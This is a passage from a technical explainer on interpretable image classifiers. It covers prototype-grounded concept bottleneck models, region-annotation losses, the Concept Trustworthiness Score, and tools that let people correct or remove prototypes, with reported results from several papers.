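During training, a decoder generates a picture for each prototype, and the model encodes that picture to get the prototype's embedding. The embedding therefore cannot contain information that is missing from the picture. Halfway through training, the model replaces each generated picture with the most similar part of a real training image. The picture may still contain details that people overlook, such as the traces of JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet.

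The definition "looks like one of these" slightly overstates the resemblance, because the weights depend only on the differences between the similarities. Similarities of 1, 0 and 0 give the same weights as 9, 8 and 8. A part that resembles none of the prototypes therefore still gets the concepts of the closest one. Training favours prototypes whose pixels match the part, but as with ProtoPNet, nothing ensures that a person would agree that they match.

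The table compares PGCMs with ordinary CBMs. Concept accuracy is the average of two accuracies, one on images that show the concept and one on images that do not. In the digit task, the models add two coloured digits.

| Dataset | Concepts, CBM (%) | Concepts, PGCM (%) | Task, CBM (%) | Task, PGCM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| CelebA | 81.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
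| CUB | 89.9 | 90.0 | 63.6 | 63.4 |

The result on CUB provides little evidence about grounding, because Colamonaco and colleagues treated each photograph as a single part instead of dividing the bird into parts. They also trained the model on embeddings from a network that had already learned to predict both species and concepts. The model had 350 prototypes for 200 species, so many prototypes could each have represented one species and carried that species' concept labels. The model could then have predicted "white belly" without having learned to recognise white bellies in the photographs.

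### Repairing wrong rows

The table also makes some mistakes easy to repair. Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the digit task as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. After training, some prototypes showed one digit but listed another. Correcting the lists raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.8% to 97.8%, and deleting those prototypes instead raised it from 92.9% to 96.9%. In an ordinary CBM, the same mistake would be hidden in the extractor's weights.

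Colamonaco and colleagues report no test of whether people can find the wrong rows in the table. A picture of a 3 listed as a 1 is easy to spot, but the table for CelebA has 120 prototypes and includes concepts such as "pointy nose", on which people may disagree. Adding prototypes makes the model more accurate but gives the user more to check.

A correct row can also mislead. If the picture shows a whole grebe and the list includes "white belly", a user will find nothing wrong, even though new photographs may match the prototype because of the neck.

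### A few labelled examples against reasoning shortcuts

PGCMs learn from concept labels throughout the training set. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) use only a handful of labelled examples to stop neurosymbolic systems from satisfying their rules with the wrong concepts. They train each system to satisfy the rules while taking into account how similar each input is to these examples. They report that this effectively avoids these shortcuts even with extremely little data.

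The earlier digit-sum example suggests why this can work. Images of a 3 and a 2, labelled only with their sum, 5, can be read in six ways. If the first image lies close to an example labelled "3", the network is more likely to read it as a 3, and the second must then be a 2 for the sum to be 5. So one labelled example can help determine the meaning of unlabelled digits.

This reasoning assumes that images close together in the embedding space show the same concept. That is plausible for digits, which differ mainly in shape. But a photograph of a bird shows many concepts at once, so one labelled "red eye" might lie closest to photographs of the same species or of other birds on water.

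### Prototypes trained on outlined concepts

A network can learn which part of the bird a label refers to if it is trained with outlines of the concepts in the images. In *HyperPg*, Li, Rudolf and colleagues (2024) used such outlines to train HyperPgNet, a network in which every prototype belongs to one concept from the start. For CUB, they chose 30 attributes and left out small ones such as eye colour. They made the outlines with SAM 2, a model that outlines objects around given points, using the body parts marked in CUB. To outline a belly, they gave SAM 2 the point on the belly as a positive example and the points on other parts as negative ones. They then used CUB's attribute labels to assign each outline a concept.

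One training loss raises the average response of a concept's prototypes to patches that show the concept and lowers it elsewhere. A second loss, called "Right for the Right Concept", is meant to stop the prototypes from responding to pixels outside the outline. All species share the prototypes, so a prototype for white bellies is not penalized for responding to many species, whereas ProtoPNet would penalize it.

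HyperPgNet identified 76.5% of the birds in uncropped photographs without the "Right for the Right Concept" loss and 74.1% with it. ProtoPNet reached 68.0% with the same encoder and used 2,000 prototypes, compared with HyperPgNet's 300. The loss reduced accuracy more on car models, from 88.6% to 81.2%.

The evidence that the prototypes match their concepts consists of example images. In one, a prototype for a white head responds mainly to the head when the network is trained with the loss. Without the loss, it also responds to other bright areas of the bird's body. A few examples can't show how often the loss has this effect.

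The shape of the prototypes could also make them harder to interpret. Each one has a direction $\alpha$ and gives higher scores to patches whose cosine similarity to $\alpha$ is closer to a learned value $\mu$. If $\mu = 1$, the highest-scoring patches all point in the same direction as $\alpha$, but if $\mu = 0$, every patch at right angles to $\alpha$ gets the highest score, even if those patches have nothing in common. The designers consider this an advantage because one prototype can cover several groups of patches, but it is a risk for a user who wants each prototype to have one meaning.

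### Evidence maps trained on marked regions

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, apply region annotations directly to a concept bottleneck, without prototypes. Their *evidence-aligned CBM* (EA-CBM) uses the vision transformer of CLIP, which computes a vector $F(p)$ for each cell $p$ of a 16-by-16 grid. Each concept $c$ has a learned filter $w_c$, which gives every cell a score:

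$$e_c(p) = w_c \cdot F(p) + b_c.$$

These scores form the concept's *evidence map*. Their average is the concept's value, and a linear layer predicts the class from the values of all concepts. A user can therefore see exactly how much each cell adds to "white belly". During training, the model also learns from three region losses:

- *Region-filter matching* averages the vectors inside the marked belly and requires the result to resemble the filter for "white belly" more than the filter for any other concept.
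- *Spatial concept grounding* pushes the evidence up inside the marked region and down outside it. The inside and the outside count equally, so a small region such as an eye matters as much as a large one.
- *Matched regional perturbations* disguise the belly with blurred image content and noise, then do the same to other regions of the bird, similar in size where possible. The concept's value should fall more when the belly disappears than when another region does.

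The last loss is needed because the transformer's vector for the belly may also contain information about the head, so an evidence map could peak on the belly even though the evidence comes from the head.

Yan and colleagues trained on CUB's labels for each photograph rather than its class-level labels. They marked each body part with a square around its annotated point. Once trained, the model takes only the photograph as input.

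### The Concept Trustworthiness Score

To check where a model finds its evidence, Yan and colleagues adapted a measure from Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The original *Concept Trustworthiness Score* (CTS) first finds the region $r_c(x)$ of image $x$ that matters most for predicting concept $c$. It then checks whether the annotated region $r_c^{\mathrm{gt}}(x)$ lies inside it. If $\mathcal{I}_c$ is the set of images that show concept $c$ and there are $C$ concepts, the score is the average

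$$S = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}_c|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{I}_c} \mathbb{1}\{r_c^{\mathrm{gt}}(x) \subseteq r_c(x)\}.$$

Yan and colleagues locate the evidence for a concept by applying Grad-CAM to the concept's value. They draw a 90-by-90-pixel window around the highest point of the heatmap and count a hit if the window overlaps the annotated region. In CUB, each part is annotated with only a point, so the window must contain that point.

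The table shows the scores on six datasets. ProtoCBM is a model from Huang and colleagues that predicts concepts from local matches with prototypes. The column "best other" gives the highest score among ten other concept models, none of which uses prototypes.

| Dataset | ProtoCBM | PGCM | Best other | EA-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (PACO-LVIS) | 32.7 | 46.2 | 56.0 | 83.2 |
| Animals and vehicles (Pascal-Part) | 36.0 | 50.9 | 59.5 | 89.7 |
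| Building façades (MonuMAI) | 61.8 | 62.2 | 64.5 | 91.0 |
| Artificial birds (FunnyBirds) | 55.6 | 60.4 | 88.2 | 99.4 |
| CUB | 27.6 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 98.4 |
| CelebA | 62.9 | 73.0 | 91.3 | 99.9 |

The models designed to show their evidence as prototypes scored below the best of the others on every dataset. This was true of the PGCM even though Yan and colleagues trained its segmentation network on the region annotations. In this experiment, the PGCM divided the birds into parts and identified only 66.0% of the birds, compared with 84.4% for a linear classifier on the same encoder. However, both prototype models were designed for other encoders, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

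Removing the three region losses on CUB made the EA-CBM much worse at locating concepts, but did not reduce its species accuracy or its concept precision. Its CTS fell from 98.4 to 17.8, while species accuracy went from 85.9% to 86.2% and average precision on concepts from 32.0% to 32.8%. A window at a random position would contain a given point well inside the picture about 16% of the time, since it covers $90^2/224^2$ of the image. Without the region losses, the highest points of the maps were therefore hardly better than random positions.

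The model can learn to locate concepts from few annotations. With regions marked on 5% of the training images, or 200 photographs in CUB, the score was 81.7. When those 200 photographs were also the only ones with concept labels, it was 85.5, compared with 13.4 for the same model without region losses. Species accuracy fell by one percentage point, to 84.9%. Average precision on concepts fell more, from 32.0% to 23.0%, so the model recognised concepts less well with so few labels.

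The results also depend on the encoder. With an older convolutional version of CLIP, the EA-CBM scored 76.2 on CUB and identified 54.3% of the birds, while a linear classifier on the same encoder identified 67.1%.

### When the map is right and the value is not

There is reason to be cautious about the high scores, because the window is 40% as wide as the image, so near misses also count. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the score as an upper limit on how often the highest point falls inside the region itself.

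The comparison also gives the EA-CBM an advantage. Its Grad-CAM map is the positive part of its evidence map, apart from a constant and the scale, and spatial concept grounding trains the evidence map directly. On CUB, the training squares are centred on the same kind of points that the test uses. Most of the other models compute concepts from a single vector for the whole image, so Grad-CAM estimates each concept's location indirectly.

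A more direct test is to cover the region and measure how the concept's value changes. Yan and colleagues covered either the correct body part or another area of the same bird with a uniform colour, and counted how often covering the correct part lowered the value more. If location made no difference, this would happen about half the time.

| Model on CUB | CTS | Right part matters more (%) |
|---|---|---|
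| EA-CBM, no region losses | 17.8 | 66.3 |
| EA-CBM, matching and grounding only | 98.2 | 66.6 |
| EA-CBM, perturbations only | 23.5 | 95.2 |
| EA-CBM, all three losses | 98.4 | 96.1 |
| PGCM | 51.7 | 83.7 |

With only the matching and grounding losses, the map almost always pointed to the right part, but covering that part affected the value no more than in a model with no region losses. With only the perturbation loss, the value depended on the right part, but the map usually pointed elsewhere. So neither a high nor a low CTS establishes whether the value depends on the marked region.

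The PGCM also did much better on this test than you would expect from its CTS. On three of the six datasets, it beat the EA-CBM on a related measure, which divides the extra drop from covering the right part by the typical change from covering another part. The EA-CBM again had an advantage, because its training included a similar task that hid the regions in a different way.

Like the consistency score for prototypes, both tests measure location, so neither shows whether the model responds to the right property. The CTS also uses only images that show the concept, so it does not penalise a unit that detects a white belly on every bird. The EA-CBM's average precision on CUB's concepts was about 32%, the best among the models compared but far below the CTS of 98.4. Noisy labels and rare concepts account for some of the gap, but the model is clearly much better at finding the belly than at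 judging its colour.

### People correcting prototypes

Region annotations have to exist before training. People can also inspect a network's prototypes after training and change the ones that make no sense to them.

*Interactive Disentanglement* (Stammer, Memmel and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this kind, the Interactive Concept Swapping Network. It learns from pairs of images that share a known concept. The network swaps the part of the two embeddings meant to represent that concept, then has to reconstruct both images. For example, given a red cube and a red ball, it swaps the colour parts. If those parts also encoded shape, the swap would turn the cube into a ball and the reconstruction would fail. Training therefore pushes other information out of the swapped part and ties each concept to its own prototypes. People can then correct the prototypes directly instead of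 commenting on explanations of individual predictions.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) presents ProtoPDebug, which lets people reject prototypes that respond to something irrelevant. It shows each prototype with training images that match it strongly. When a user clicks a match that looks wrong, the program cuts out that patch and retrains the network with a penalty meant to keep prototypes away from it. One click can replace many outlines because it applies to every image where the prototype would have matched the same thing.

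An irrelevant feature can influence a ProtoPNet's prediction only through the prototypes, and the method relies on this. It also relies on users seeing the feature, and they have no reason to click on a prototype that reacts to something they can't easily see, such as JPEG compression.

#### Splitting a prototype in two

Some prototypes mix two useful concepts, so they should not be deleted. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prototype whose patches show both heads and wings. Their program, YoursProtoP, splits such a prototype in PIPNet. It copies the prototype, and a user sorts its patches into concept A, concept B and "something else". It then trains the original on A and the copy on B, and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged. PIPNet's prototypes compete for every patch, so a stronger response from one of the two means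 a weaker response from the other.

The researchers tested this with 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. For each dataset, the program selected the ten prototypes whose patches fell into the most dissimilar groups.

| Dataset | Judged inconsistent before (%) | Judged more consistent after the split (%) | Agreement between participants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
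| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

The last column shows how often participants agreed on which concept a patch belonged to. Michalski and colleagues suggest that agreement was low for pets because some pet prototypes mixed more than two concepts. The whole task took six to ten minutes on average.

The ratings may be too favourable, since the people who gave them had just sorted the patches themselves, and the splits weren't compared with a baseline such as a random split. However, an automatic measure supports the ratings. When the program split ten CUB prototypes without human help, the average share of a prototype's best patches that showed the same body part rose from 0.84 to 0.90, and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. On computer-generated birds, though, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

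Participants never had to name concepts A and B. Splitting a prototype makes it easier to name, but both halves still need the same tests as any other prototype.

#### Removing prototypes in real time

Retraining after every correction is slow. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid it by describing many good models in advance. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models whose loss stays below a chosen limit. Finding the full set for a neural network is not feasible, so the researchers keep the encoder and the prototypes fixed and vary only the weights $w$ of the last layer. Close to the best weights $w^*$, the loss is approximately

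$$\ell(w) \approx \ell(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top H (w - w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The weights with a loss below the limit therefore form an ellipsoid. Removing prototype $j$ means setting $w_j = 0$, which cuts a slice through the ellipsoid. If the slice is empty, the prototype can't be removed without exceeding the limit.

Suppose there are two prototypes, both with a weight of 1, and

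$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The best loss is 1.0 and the limit is 1.1. Setting the weight of one prototype to 0 would raise the loss by 0.1, to the limit. If the other weight rose to 1.5 to compensate, the loss would increase by only 0.075. The program makes such adjustments within seconds. In one of the paper's examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, quite different one.

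In a user study, the researchers added a coloured square to every training photograph of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species. The resulting network had 1,509 prototypes, and the researchers identified 27 that clearly responded to the squares. They then asked people recruited online to find and remove such prototypes. They kept 31 of the 51 submissions, rejecting those in which the participant found two or fewer of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. The results therefore describe only people who did reasonably well at the task.

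These participants removed an average of 80.8 prototypes, three times as many as the researchers had listed. Applying the removals took an average of 2.1 minutes of computing time, compared with 93.7 minutes for ProtoPDebug. Accuracy on photographs without squares fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points. So the removals got rid of misleading prototypes but did not make the network better at recognising birds.

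They also left some traces of the squares. Donnelly and colleagues examined the models produced from the feedback of one participant who had found all 27 prototypes. Seven prototypes that focused on squares remained in Donnelly and colleagues' model, and 21 in ProtoPDebug's. Their program guarantees that a rejected prototype has no weight, but it can't reject prototypes that the user overlooked, and its adjustments may even give those prototypes more weight. Bright squares are also much easier to spot than water around a grebe.

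The researchers then applied the program to a network that classifies skin lesions. Ten of its 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them, without expert help, left 12 and raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The program warned that removing the tenth would push the loss over its limit. When the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the model depended on a prototype that seemed to have little to do with the disease.
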